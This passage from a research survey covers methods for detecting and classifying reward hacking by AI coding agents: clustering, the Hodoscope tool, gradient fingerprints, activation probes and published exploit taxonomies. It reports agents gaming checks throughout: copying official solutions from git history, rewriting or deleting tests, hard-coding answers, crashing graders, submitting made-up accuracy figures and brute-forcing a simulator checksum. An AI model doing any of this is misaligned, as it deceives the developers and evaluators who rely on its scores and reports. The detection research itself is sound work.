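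Measures of wording and embedding distance did much worse. Correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text whatever their approach, because they restate the problem and format the answer in the same way. Conversely, when Lee and colleagues reworded solutions without changing the approach, the reworded pairs were further apart than pairs with different approaches.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports better results from embeddings. It removes the final answers, embeds the remaining reasoning and clusters it separately for each problem. Against human labels, the clustering had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84. The two papers used different solutions and different tests, so their results do not directly conflict. They suggest that users should check an embedding against human labels for their own task.

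A grouping that works on existing outputs can fail once a model trains against it. Li and colleagues rewarded four-word sequences that appeared in no other attempt. On mathematics problems, the model often earned this reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. Its average accuracy was 22.5 percent, compared with 23.4 percent for ordinary training and 26.9 percent for training with the learned classifier.

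Lee and colleagues found that training can also exploit a language-model judge, although such a judge is harder to fool. They rewarded a small model for solutions that one judge placed in small groups, and used a second judge only for measurement. During training, the number of distinct approaches fell by 18 percent according to the first judge and by 38 percent according to the second. The model had learned to produce solutions that looked different to the first judge.

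This is a warning about methods like Hu and colleagues', though their own results were more encouraging. On 20 competition problems, people found that the trained model covered more of the known human methods on four and the same number on the other 16. But Hu and colleagues compared it with the model before this training, not with one given ordinary reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues tested only one small model, so neither result settles whether a better judge would stay reliable.

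All these methods compare attempts at the same problem. A detector for reward exploits also has to recognise the same exploit in a different task, so it must remove task-specific details.

### Hodoscope: summarise first, then compare

*Hodoscope* describes a tool that does this for coding agents, helping a person find suspicious behaviour without saying in advance what to look for. The motivation was a case in which an agent ran "git log", which lists a project's past changes, and found the official solution there. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a judge, labelled this a routine step and flagged the problem only after the researchers described the exploit.

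The tool works in five steps:

1. It splits each transcript into single actions, such as running a command or editing a file. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason.
2. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers.
3. A method called t-SNE places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, trying to keep similar ones close together.
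4. The tool estimates how densely each group of transcripts covers each part of the map. A group might be one model's runs, or all runs on one version of a benchmark.
5. It highlights the places where one group is much denser than the others, and suggests an order in which to read the actions.

The quantity in the fourth and fifth steps is

Δ(p) = f(p) − (average density of the other groups at p),

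where f(p) is the density of the group under review at point p. The reading order favours actions with a high Δ that are also far from those already chosen, so that a reviewer doesn't read the same behaviour twenty times.

The summaries determine which actions count as the same. The instructions tell the model to leave out file paths and the names of libraries and functions, and to describe failed actions as failures. For example, reading lines 360 to 380 of a file in the Django web framework becomes "reading a range of lines from a source file", and the same action in a mathematics library should get almost the same summary. The developers tuned these instructions on 19 ordinary actions, none of which involved reward hacking.

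### What it found

The researchers tried the tool on about 63,000 actions from three sets of coding tasks. In each case they identified the problem after less than ten minutes of reading.

The first was Commit0, a benchmark that removes most of the code from a software library and asks an agent to rewrite it. The map showed a cluster of commands that searched the project's history, with far more from the model MiniMax-M2.5 than from others. The benchmark had left the original code in that history, and the agent was copying it back. Nobody had reported this flaw before. After the maintainers removed the history, the scores of five models fell:

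| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

MiniMax-M2.5 also took almost four times as long on the corrected benchmark, which fits the explanation that it had been copying. The evidence for the other models is weaker. All ten scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests there were only 16 tasks, so a fall of 12.5 points would be a difference of only two tasks.

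The second set was ImpossibleBench, whose tasks cannot be solved honestly, so any agent that passes must have cheated. The researchers compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks and on the original, solvable versions. Several separate clusters appeared only on the impossible tasks. In one, the agent changed what the tests expected, in another it added special cases to the program, and in a third it added hidden variables that tracked earlier calls, so the program could behave differently when a test repeated a request.

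These clusters show that the method can separate kinds of cheating, but they do not match the reward flaws exactly. Changing the tests requires permission to edit them, as in C4. Special cases and hidden variables both fit the program to particular tests, so an engineer could reasonably assign them to one flaw, in which case the method has split that flaw into two clusters.

The third set came from SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real software bugs. An early evaluation of the model iQuest-Coder-V1 used outdated software images that contained the future fixes. Others had already reported this, and the tool found it again. Only 79 of the model's 4,006 actions used "git log", but they formed a visible cluster.

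### What the ablations show

The researchers removed the steps one at a time to find out which mattered. They counted how many actions a reviewer would have to read, in the suggested order, before reaching the first clear case of cheating. The table gives averages over ten runs, each on a random half of the data.

| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
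| No comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| No use of density at all | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Older, weaker models for summaries and embeddings | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN, compared across groups | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

On SWE-bench, embedding the raw text instead of summaries moved the first case from about rank 3 to rank 31, no better than a random order. *Hodoscope* suggests that raw text can cluster by task or tool instead of by behaviour. The agents, actions and embedding model were the same in both versions, so the change came from how the text was abstracted before embedding, which largely determined which actions counted as similar. The effect was much smaller on the other two sets, where raw text still beat a random order.

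Weaker models wrote summaries that worked about as well, so the instructions probably matter more than the model that follows them.

Good summaries were not enough without a suitable comparison. The researchers also applied HDBSCAN, the clustering method from the crash-sorting experiment, to the summaries. They clustered the other groups' actions, then ranked the target group's actions by how badly they fitted those clusters. Even with settings chosen using the correct answers, the first case on SWE-bench appeared only at rank 87. They attribute this to the ranking treating a single odd action much like one that a model repeats many times.

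These figures measure how soon a reviewer finds one example of a flaw, not whether all exploits of that flaw fall in one cluster or whether that cluster also contains honest actions.

Honest actions are hard to exclude because the tool examines actions one at a time. The summarising model is given an action and its result, but not the task. A developer may run "git log" for good reasons, so whether an agent is cheating by running it depends on what the agent does next. Likewise, adding a lookup table could get the same summary in C3 and C5, because only the task description shows that C5 was supposed to use one.

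The method also needs a comparison group that behaves differently, because the density difference would be near zero if every model used an exploit equally often. An exploit that occurs in only one run may not form a visible cluster. An unusual cluster may be a legitimate habit of one model, so a person has to decide whether it is an exploit.

What the person finds can help an automatic judge, but not always. When the researchers added six examples from ImpossibleBench to a judge's instructions, the chance that GPT-4o-mini would rank a random hacked run above a random honest one rose from 62 to 68 percent. For the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, it fell from 97 to 93 percent, possibly because the examples made it focus on those tricks over others.

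### Results on the coding cases

The table applies each level to the five coding cases under three assumptions: C1 to C4 are attempts at one task and C5 is an attempt at another, C3 and C5 use the same few lines of code to read a table, and C4's program would fail the original tests. The true pairs are C1–C2, C1–C3 and C2–C3.

| Rule | Groups | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording: long shared stretches of code | {C1}, {C2}, {C3, C5}, {C4} | 0 | 0 |
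| Meaning: same steps | {C1, C2}, {C3, C5}, {C4} | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Function: same outputs on the test inputs | {C1, C2, C3}, {C4}, {C5} | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy, judged without the task: "uses stored answers" | {C1, C2, C3, C5}, {C4} | 1/2 | 1 |
| Strategy, judged with the task: "stores answers it should calculate" | {C1, C2, C3}, {C4}, {C5} | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy, judged with the task: "passes without solving the task" | {C1, C2, C3, C4}, {C5} | 1/2 | 1 |

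Matching programs by wording finds no true pair, and the only match it produces is between an exploit and an honest program. Matching by meaning adds the pair C1–C2, because renaming variables does not change a program's steps.

The perfect score for function is misleading because the cases include no honest solution to the task in C1. An honest solution would give the same outputs on the test inputs, so it would be grouped with the exploits. Fresh inputs would separate it from the exploits, but might also separate C3 from C1.

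Grouping by strategy works best, provided that the judge knows the task and describes the strategy at the right level of detail. The last two rows use the same judge and the same information, and differ only in the description of the strategy. Both descriptions are accurate, but the narrower one gives the right groups because it describes the flaw, which is that the verifier checks only answers the agent can store. A judge that did not know about this flaw could just as reasonably choose the broader description and merge C4 with the rest.

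As with states and movement, we could sort the boat runs correctly from written summaries only if the summaries mentioned that the targets had already given reward.

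## Same signal inside the model: gradients and activations

The rules so far compare what an agent does or writes. But a model can write the same kind of answer whether it solved the problem or used a leaked solution. Another rule counts two exploits as the same if they engage the model's parameters or activations in the same way, whatever the output looks like.

A neural network's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. Its *activations* are the numbers it calculates from a particular input. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of activations for that token. Apart from rounding, the model, the prompt and the text determine these activations, so they add no new information, but they can make a difference much easier to detect.

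### Gradient fingerprints

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where a model's written reasoning looks honest. The prompt for a maths problem contained the correct answer, 6, as a disguised hint. The model wrote plausible reasoning that ended in 6 and never mentioned the hint. Without the hint, it answered 5.

Their method, GRIFT, describes each response by its *gradient*, which gives the direction in which training would change the parameters to make that response more likely. It works in six steps:

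1. It compares each layer's activations with those of the layer before, and keeps the five layers where they differ most.
2. It adds a small set of trainable parameters, called LoRA adapters, to those layers and freezes the rest of the model. It then calculates the gradient of −Σ log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) for the adapters alone, where x is the prompt and yₜ is the response's t-th token.
3. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed random matrix, which shortens it to 1,024 numbers while roughly preserving angles, and scales the result to length 1. This is the fingerprint.
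4. It sorts the fingerprints into two clusters with k-means.
5. An expert reads the 16 responses closest to each centre and decides which cluster is the hacking one. In the experiments, a language model that did not know the flaw played the expert.
6. Each response gets a score between 0 and 1:

S = exp(−d_H) / ( exp(−d_H) + exp(−d_N) )

Here d_H and d_N are the squared distances from the fingerprint to the centres of the hacking and non-hacking clusters. If they are 0.4 and 1.0, the score is 0.67/(0.67 + 0.37), or about 0.65.

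If two responses have loss gradients g₁ and g₂, a small training step of size η on the first changes the loss on the second by about −η g₁ · g₂. When the gradients point in similar directions, learning one response therefore makes the other more likely. Two exploits could reasonably be considered the same in this sense, but a shared writing style could also produce this effect.

### How well fingerprints find exploits

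Wang and colleagues tested GRIFT against two other methods. In the first, a language model reads the reasoning and judges it. The second, TRACE, cuts the reasoning short at several points and forces an answer, since a model that can earn the reward after very little reasoning has probably used a shortcut. The table gives the F-measure.

| Task | Flaw | GRIFT | TRACE | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
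| Maths, early in training | The prompt contains the answer, disguised as a problem ID | 77% at step 5 | At most 53% | At most 43% |
| Code | The prompt contains a similar hint | About 80% | About 60% | About 10% |
| Logic | There are few answer choices, so the model can guess | About 80% | About 60% | About 40% |

For maths and code, the labels came from swapping the correct hint for a wrong one. A response counted as honest if it stayed correct, and as an exploit if it became wrong. For logic, GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was sound.

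On the maths task at step 5, clustering gradients made exploits easier to find than clustering activations (65 percent) or text embeddings (58 percent). But the clusters were mixed. At step 10, 34 percent of the responses in the hacking cluster were honest. On the code task, only 55 to 59 percent of the "honest" cluster was honest, although the expert had approved 94 to 100 percent of the responses near its centre. The method also failed on maths by step 20, when more than 90 percent of responses were exploits. K-means tends to produce groups of more similar size, and the F-measure fell to 16 percent.

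### Concept directions

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, define their signal without using any exploits from the task. They built 80 pairs of sentences, none about coding, that differ in whether the speaker takes an illegitimate shortcut. In one pair, the speaker either closes support tickets without fixing anything, because the metric counts closures, or fixes the underlying problem.

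For each sentence they recorded the activations h at the last token, in layers 60 to 75 percent of the way through the model. The *concept direction* is the average difference within N = 60 of the pairs:

d = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

The score of a new text is h · d, which measures how far its activations point in that direction. In all 20 remaining pairs, the shortcut sentence scored higher than its partner. Wu and Tang used the same method to build directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated.

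Two small language models were then trained on programming problems with permission to rewrite the test function, which is the flaw in C4. For about ten steps, the models often wrote new tests that their own programs failed. They then mostly attempted honest solutions until about step 25, when they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always passed.

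Training hardly changed the directions. Wu and Tang extracted them again from a model trained with write access and from one trained without it. Every new direction was within about 8 degrees of the corresponding direction in the original model (a cosine of at least 0.99). A detector can therefore use the same direction throughout training, whereas the codes that Tang and colleagues learned for states could change during an experiment.

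The shortcut direction also ranked a random exploiting run above a random non-exploiting one 97 percent of the time, compared with 51 to 57 percent for directions that measured verbosity, formality and code style. The deception and evaluation directions tracked hacking less closely.

### Detecting an exploit is not identifying its flaw

Neither result shows that two exploits with similar signals use the same flaw. Each of GRIFT's tasks has one main flaw, so the responses that exploit that flaw are the same as the responses that exploit any flaw. A method that groups all cheating together would score the same as one that identifies flaws.

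GRIFT also sorts responses into only two clusters. On the logic task, a third cluster appeared by step 25, and forcing the responses into two lowered the F-measure. The third cluster might be another kind of exploit or another kind of honest reasoning. On the maths task, using four clusters lowered the F-measure from 75 to 63 percent. But this score only measures how well exploits are separated from honest work, so separating exploits of one flaw from exploits of another would not raise it.

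Wu and Tang's averaging removes most of the information about particular flaws. Their other pairs cover shortcuts such as adding keywords to satisfy an evaluator and priming people before they answer a survey. Suppose each difference hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ is the sum of a part common to all shortcuts and a part specific to that pair, and the specific parts have equal lengths and unrelated directions. Averaging 60 pairs keeps the common part, but the average of the specific parts is only about 1/√60, or 13 percent, as long as each one.

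Projecting activations onto a single direction also reduces each run to one number, so two exploits can have the same shortcut score but very different activations. For example, if d is (1, 0), activations of (3, 2) and (3, −2) both score 3, although they are 4 apart.

*Probes*, simple classifiers trained on activations, depend heavily on their labels. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 coding runs and trained probes to detect shortcuts. Their label covers tampering with tests, hard-coding outputs, adding special cases and bypassing the evaluation, so C1 to C4 would all get the same label. When comparing a run with a shortcut to one without on the same problem, the best probe using activations produced while the agent was writing ranked the shortcut run higher 98.7 percent of the time. Adding features of the final code and tests raised this to 99.7 percent.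 A probe that required the model to reread the finished files scored 99.8 percent.

They also trained probes to detect only successful exploits, meaning shortcuts that pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, one such probe ranked successful exploits correctly 98.7 percent of the time. On shortcut attempts in general it scored 30.3 percent, much worse than guessing. Only 294 of the 11,003 attempts in the training data for these problems counted as successful, so the probe had learned to treat nearly all the others as negative examples. When trained on labels for attempts instead, the same type of probe scored 96.2 percent on attempts. A probe can therefore learn different groupings from the same activations, depending on its training labels.

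Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that represent activations as a list of features. Only a few features are active at once, and they often match concepts that people recognise. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the activations of a model fine-tuned on reward hacking from those of a model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. On models trained on mixtures of the two, the classifier's F-measure against GPT-4o's judgments was between 76 and 95 percent. Some features may be specific to one flaw, but the training labels recorded only which model produced the text, so checking this would require labels for the flaws.

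### An experiment with several flaws

A direct test would be to train one model on tasks with several known flaws, cluster its fingerprints or activations without using the flaw labels, and score the clusters against those labels with purity and inverse purity. Each task should allow several exploits, and each flaw should occur in many tasks, because otherwise the clusters might only separate the tasks. No published study appears to have done this.

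Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, come closest. They trained models on programming problems whose test software had three known flaws. A program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit before the tests finished, or tamper with the file that configures the tests.

They gave a model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might exploit the tests. They recorded the activations just before the model answered and built a direction for each of the three abilities by subtracting average activations, much as Wu and Tang did. On new examples, the directions ranked strong answers above weak ones 86, 90 and 85 percent of the time. On a kind of exploit they had left out when building the directions, the figures were 82, 86 and 81 percent.

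This suggests that different flaws share most of the signal, which helps a detector recognise a new exploit but not distinguish it from an old one. When Beigi and colleagues blocked two of the three exploits partway through training, the model moved to the third, which then made up 85 to 91 percent of its exploits. Its answers about the remaining exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before it began to use that exploit more. The model can therefore tell the flaws apart when asked about them, but the experiment did not test whether its activations form a separate cluster for each one.

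The evidence for specific signals is better in *reward models*, networks trained to score an agent's output. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared good answers with matched versions that each contained one of 13 kinds of fault, such as a missing caveat. For each kind that fooled a reward model most, they calculated a direction from the differences in the model's activations. These directions had an average cosine of 0.40 with a direction for general style, so they overlapped with style but were mostly distinct from it.

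Liu and colleagues then removed parts of these directions from the calculation of the score. They measured how much more often eight reward models preferred the good answer:

| What they removed | Average change on the targeted faults |
|---|---|
| The style direction only | −0.8 points |
| The part of each direction unrelated to style | +5.3 points |
| The full directions | +16.7 points |

Removing the full directions improved results on other kinds of fault by only 2.1 points. This suggests the directions are specific, but the reward models already chose correctly about 90 percent of the time on those faults, which left little room to improve. Liu and colleagues used the fault labels to build the directions, so the result does not show that clustering would find the same groups without labels.

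The HACKTRACE runs are not well suited to the missing experiment, although a judge sorted them into eight categories, because the type of shortcut varies with the prompt. Where the agent could edit the tests, 98.2 percent of the shortcuts in the test data involved editing them. Where it could not, it had a different prompt and had to use other shortcuts. A clustering that separated C4 from C1 on these data might therefore only have separated the two prompts.

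### When a general signal is enough

A signal common to all exploits may measure a general tendency to cheat, or something broader. *Breaking Bad* (2026) studies activations associated with a task "going badly". The paper builds this signal without examples of hacking, finds that the signal precedes hacks, and tests whether it helps cause them by *steering*, which changes activations while the model runs. An honest agent struggling with a hard problem could have the same signal, so a rule based on it could group honest failures with exploits of every flaw.

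On the coding cases, a signal that measured only cheating would put C1, C2, C3 and C4 in one class and leave out C5. Its recall would be 1 and its precision 1/2, the same as for a judge who groups programs by whether they pass without solving the task.

Finding a shared internal signal is harder in the boat agents than in language models. Language models learn from text that discusses cheating, but a boat agent trained only on points has no obvious reason to represent the difference between exploiting the score and racing well. Two separately trained networks can also represent the same thing with different activations, so if one agent learned B1 and another learned B2, comparing their activations directly would be meaningless.

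A general signal is still useful if the response to every exploit is the same, such as sending the run to a reviewer or reducing its reward. It is also useful for flaws nobody has found yet, provided honest runs rarely trigger it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on a reward model's activations using only two labels, "genuine" and "exploit". Training grouped all the exploits together, whatever flaw they used. A detector trained on one of three problems (flattery, excessive length or cheating on code) also helped suppress the others.

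Someone who has to count or repair the flaws needs more than a general signal. C1 and C4 might have identical scores, but fixing C1 means testing the program on inputs whose answers it cannot store, while fixing C4 means protecting the test file.

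## Same category: taxonomies of reward hacking

A signal for cheating in general cannot distinguish C1 from C4, but a person who reads the two programs can immediately see that one stores the expected answers and the other edits the tests. People can also use such differences to draw up a list of categories, and count two exploits as the same if they fall in the same category.

### What the lists classify

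Researchers published several such lists in 2026. The most detailed is in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026). Its benchmark, TRACE (unrelated to the detection method of the same name), contains 517 coding transcripts, 249 of them honest, and a list of 54 headings such as "test deletion" and "comment flooding". Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts to illustrate particular headings, or to show honest work in similar situations, and three software engineers reviewed them.

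Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, sorts exploits by 13 models into only six categories:

- *Leakage:* finding answers in files that are not part of the task.
- *Tampering:* changing the code or settings that determine the score.
- *Sequence manipulation:* skipping required steps or faking their results.
- *Proxy gaming:* satisfying a weak format check or metric.
- *Special-casing:* fitting the output to known checks.
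- *Denial of evaluation:* crashing or stalling the grader.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) also uses six categories, but different ones: style gaming, sycophancy, evaluation gaming, environment exploitation, reward tampering and deception. It combines parts of eleven datasets, with 92,761 rows in total, and translates each dataset's labels into these categories.

Other lists came out of particular experiments. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three models to look for ways to cheat on command-line tasks, and the models produced 3,632 exploits of 331 tasks. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted three shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and gave their judges a list of nine "mechanism families". Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing runs on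 five benchmarks. The survey by Wang and colleagues has the shortest list, with four levels.

| List | Headings | What they mainly describe | Labels per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues (TRACE) | 54, in 10 groups and four broad areas | The technique, such as deleting a failing test | One or more |
| Thaman | 6 | Events in the logs, such as a change to a protected file | One or more, one of them primary |
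| Quan and colleagues (RH-Detect) | 6 | The type of behaviour and its target | One |
| Bercovich and colleagues (Terminal Wrench) | 11 | The agent's strategy | One or more |
| Prasad and colleagues (BaitBench) | 9, in four groups | What the exploit undermines, such as the held-out data | One or more |
| Luo and colleagues | 25, of which 14 are violations | The mechanism, and how strong the evidence is | One or more |
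| Wang and colleagues | 4 | What the model exploits: surface features, reasoning shortcuts, the evaluator or the environment | – |

These lists differ in their level of detail, and some of their categories also overlap only partly. TRACE groups extending a test's time limit with rewriting the test, while RH-Detect puts changes to time limits under environment exploitation and rewritten tests under evaluation gaming. Converting a total for the TRACE group into RH-Detect categories therefore requires going back to the individual labels.

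### Runs with several labels

The 11 Terminal Wrench categories overlap. Their counts add up to 6,447 across 3,632 exploits, or about 1.8 labels per exploit. The most common category is "hollow implementation" (2,243 exploits), a program that passes the tests but contains no real logic. "Output spoofing" (1,071 exploits), or fabricating the expected output, is second.

When a run can have more than one label, sharing a label is not an equivalence relation because, like closeness, it is not transitive. For example, one run might spoof its output and read the answer key, a second might only spoof its output, and a third might only read the key. The first run shares a label with each of the others, but the second and third share none.

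One solution is to count two runs as the same only if all their labels match. This gives an equivalence relation, but 11 categories allow 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 combinations of labels, and TRACE's 54 allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. Two runs of the same exploit would fall into different classes whenever a judge gave one of them an extra borderline label.

Thaman instead uses a *precedence rule*. A run's primary category is the first that applies in a fixed order: tampering, denial of evaluation, sequence manipulation, leakage, proxy gaming, special-casing. Each run therefore has exactly one primary category, so sharing a primary category is again an equivalence relation.

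The rule does this by ignoring the other labels. Suppose runs P and Q copy answers from the same leaked file, and Q also changes a setting in the scoring program. P's primary category is leakage and Q's is tampering, so the rule separates two runs that used the same leak. It also groups Q with a run R that tampered with the scoring but never opened the leaked file. If the order of precedence were reversed, P and Q would be grouped together and R would be separate.

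The classes therefore depend on the order of the categories, which Thaman chose by how directly each one attacks the evaluation. This order is better suited to reporting how severe exploits are than to counting flaws.

The order also matters for real runs. In one of Thaman's examples, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and test a model in five steps. It read the program that checked submissions and found that it never loaded the model. It then submitted made-up accuracy figures and an empty model file. Thaman classifies this as sequence manipulation, but it also fits proxy gaming, which is lower in the order. The benchmark records every category a run triggers, so the other labels are lost only if someone uses the primary category alone.

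### The coding cases

C1 and C2 fall under TRACE's heading for chains of if-statements that match the test inputs, and C3 falls under its heading for lookup tables of test answers. Both headings belong to the group "test case targeting". C4 belongs to the group "test modification", and both groups are part of the broad area "test suite exploitation".

In Thaman's list, C1 and C2 are special-casing and C4 is tampering. If the agent found C3's data file in the environment and the file was not part of the task, C3 is leakage, which takes precedence over special-casing. If the agent wrote the file itself, C3 is special-casing.

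The table assumes that whoever assigns the labels knows the task, so C5 gets none.

| List | Groups | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, 54 headings | {C1, C2}, {C3}, {C4}, {C5} | 1 | 1/3 |
| TRACE, 10 groups | {C1, C2, C3}, {C4}, {C5} | 1 | 1 |
| TRACE, four areas | {C1, C2, C3, C4}, {C5} | 1/2 | 1 |
| Thaman, agent found the file | {C1, C2}, {C3}, {C4}, {C5} | 1 | 1/3 |
| Thaman, agent wrote the file | {C1, C2, C3}, {C4}, {C5} | 1 | 1 |

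The two lists classify C3 differently because TRACE's groups are based on what the program does with a test input, while Thaman's categories can also be based on where the answers came from. TRACE's 10 groups give a perfect result here, but its other two levels do not, and the list includes no guidance on which level to use.

RH-Detect is ambiguous about C4. It lists modifying tests as a form of evaluation gaming, which would put C4 with C1, C2 and C3. But its example of reward tampering is an agent that replaces the checking function in a test file with one that always passes, and C4 could be a case of this.

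Most of these lists are too specific to coding to apply to the boat cases. A broader category such as specification gaming would cover B1, B2, B3 and B5, since in all four the boat collects points without racing. Grouping these four together gives all three true pairs but also three false ones, so recall is 1 and precision is 1/2.

### How reliable the labels are

A common measure of agreement between two labellers is *Cohen's kappa*,

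κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of cases on which they agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The engineers who reviewed TRACE agreed on the type of exploit with a kappa of 0.82. This is high, but Claude had written the transcripts to fit the categories, and the engineers rejected about 19 percent of them. Agreement would probably be lower on exploits that nobody wrote to fit a category. About 39 percent of the cases in the final set have more than one type.

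Models did much worse at detection. Deshpande and colleagues first asked them whether each transcript contained an exploit. GPT-5.2, the best model, had an average F-measure of 45 percent when it read transcripts one at a time and 63 percent when it compared them in groups. Some models accepted an exploit because the user in the transcript had accepted the work. They also tended to treat badly structured code as poor engineering, while TRACE classifies it as reward hacking, so this mismatch is partly a disagreement about what counts as reward hacking.

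The second measure, the match rate, is how often a model that has detected an exploit also describes the right type. The results are hard to interpret. The paper reports a match rate of 61 percent for GPT-5.2 on single transcripts, but elsewhere gives a range of 35 to 41 percent for all models. The models also described the exploit in their own words instead of choosing from the 54 headings, and a judge that could see the correct labels was told to be generous in deciding whether the description fitted. Choosing the right heading from the full list would probably be harder.

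Match rates also varied by category, from 60 to 95 percent for mechanical exploits such as changing tests, down to 0 to 40 percent for those that depend on intent or context, such as padding code with comments or misusing tools. People did well on both kinds. When the same model judged the same transcripts three times, its answers always agreed on test case targeting, but agreed only 57 percent of the time on runtime manipulation, which covers changes to the state of the running program.

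Thaman labels runs by applying fixed rules to their logs, so the same log always gets the same label. To check the rules, Thaman read 50 runs that the rules flagged as exploits and 50 that they did not. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, in which the agent had listed a directory but not used what it found. None of the unflagged runs was an exploit.

The audit found no exploits in 50 random runs, but it can't rule out that the rules miss almost as many exploits as they find. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. The rules flagged 6.5 percent of runs in the standard environment, or 65 in every 1,000. If 6 percent of the remaining 935 were exploits, the rules would miss about 56.

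The agreement figures for the other lists mostly cover whether a run was an exploit. Two judges in the BaitBench study agreed on 93.6 percent of runs, with a kappa of 0.87, but these figures do not cover the choice of mechanism family. In the Scale AI audit by Luo and colleagues, two authors labelled 39 runs as legitimate or not and agreed on 34. Their kappa was only 0.25 because they gave most runs the same label and would have agreed on about 83 percent by chance. One was consistently stricter than the other.

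### Acts and outcomes

Two labellers can agree on everything an agent did and still disagree about whether it was an exploit if they define the term differently. Under an *act-based* definition, an exploit is doing something forbidden, such as editing a test, while under an *outcome-based* definition, it is getting credit for work that does not do the job.

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Eight models attempted nine programming problems with faulty checkers, some of which rejected valid solutions. Runs included a tool for reporting faults, a written policy against gaming the tests, both, or neither. Gomez used an act-based definition, counting a run as an exploit if the agent hard-coded an answer or changed the test files.

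By this definition, 193 of the 1,440 runs were exploits, and in 95 of them the agent had changed the test files. In 70 of those 95 runs, the agent also submitted a correct solution. Under an outcome-based definition, these 70 runs would count as honest, which would reduce the number of exploits by 36 percent. When the checker is faulty, an agent that has solved the problem may still need to change the tests to pass, so some of these edits may have been closer to repairs than to cheating.

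Anyone writing a sameness rule has to settle this disagreement before choosing a heading. The 70 runs belong with C4 if sameness depends on the act, but if it depends on the outcome, they belong with honest solutions, and putting them with C4 would be a false merge.

The lists differ on whether an exploit has to affect the result to count. In one of Thaman's tasks, o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a large log, but it copied them from a file meant for the grader. Thaman marked the result as correct and also recorded an exploit. Thaman also counts a failed attempt to crash the grader as an exploit, while Luo and colleagues count an attempt as a violation only if it helped the agent pass. On the BaitBench task with no learnable pattern, agents often read the test answers while experimenting, although the instructions prohibited this. The judges were told to count this only if it affected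 the submitted solution.

### What categories reveal and what they hide

The main advantage of categories is that people can read them and compare them across tasks. In Gomez's results, providing both the reporting tool and the policy reduced exploits from 23.6 to 5.3 percent of runs. Hard-coded answers fell from 50 to 4, but changes to test files fell only from 35 to 15. The total alone would not have shown that changes to test files were much harder to prevent. Clusters of embeddings could show the same pattern, but only after someone had worked out what each cluster contained.

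The main weakness of these taxonomies is that one category can cover many flaws. Bercovich and colleagues note that the exploits in Terminal Wrench are specific to each task rather than to a shared testing system. Even if the 2,243 hollow implementations came in equal numbers from only 100 tasks, two chosen at random would come from the same task about 1 percent of the time. Strengthening the tests for one task would do nothing for the others, even if one calls weak tests a single flaw wherever they occur.

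BaitBench has a smaller example in which the flaws are known. In one task, the same users or devices appear in both the training and test data, so an agent can look up their past values. In another, the test data contain near-copies of training rows, so an agent can reuse the training answers. Prasad and colleagues planted these as separate shortcuts, but both fit the family "leaking benchmark data". They also instructed the judge to prefer broad families to specific guesses.

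A taxonomy's categories may not correspond to fixes either. When Thaman hid files that were not part of the task, exploits fell by 37 percent, although leakage made up only 24 percent of them. Chance may explain some of the difference, and exploits in other categories may also have depended on the same files.

Another objection is that a fixed list has no place for new exploits. Luo and colleagues found that the existing categories covered most of the new weaknesses that newer models discovered in the benchmarks. But some of these categories are very broad. "Git exploit" covers any unauthorised use of reference solutions, hidden test expectations or similar data, whether or not they came from a project's git history. "Spec loophole exploit" covers any flaw in the rules or logic of the environment or verifier.

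In one unusual loophole case, GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a program that would beat others in a simulated battle. It read the simulator's code and found that the random numbers depended on a checksum of the competing programs. It then added a number that had no effect on how its program ran, tried different values to change the checksum, and kept the one that won most often. A detector that counted by heading would record this as one more loophole, even if nobody had seen the trick before.

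## Same route from action to reward

GPT-5.6 Sol's trick in the simulated battle worked through a chain of effects, which the heading "spec loophole exploit" doesn't describe. Another rule compares such chains and counts two exploits as the same if the agent's actions affect the reward through the same causal path.

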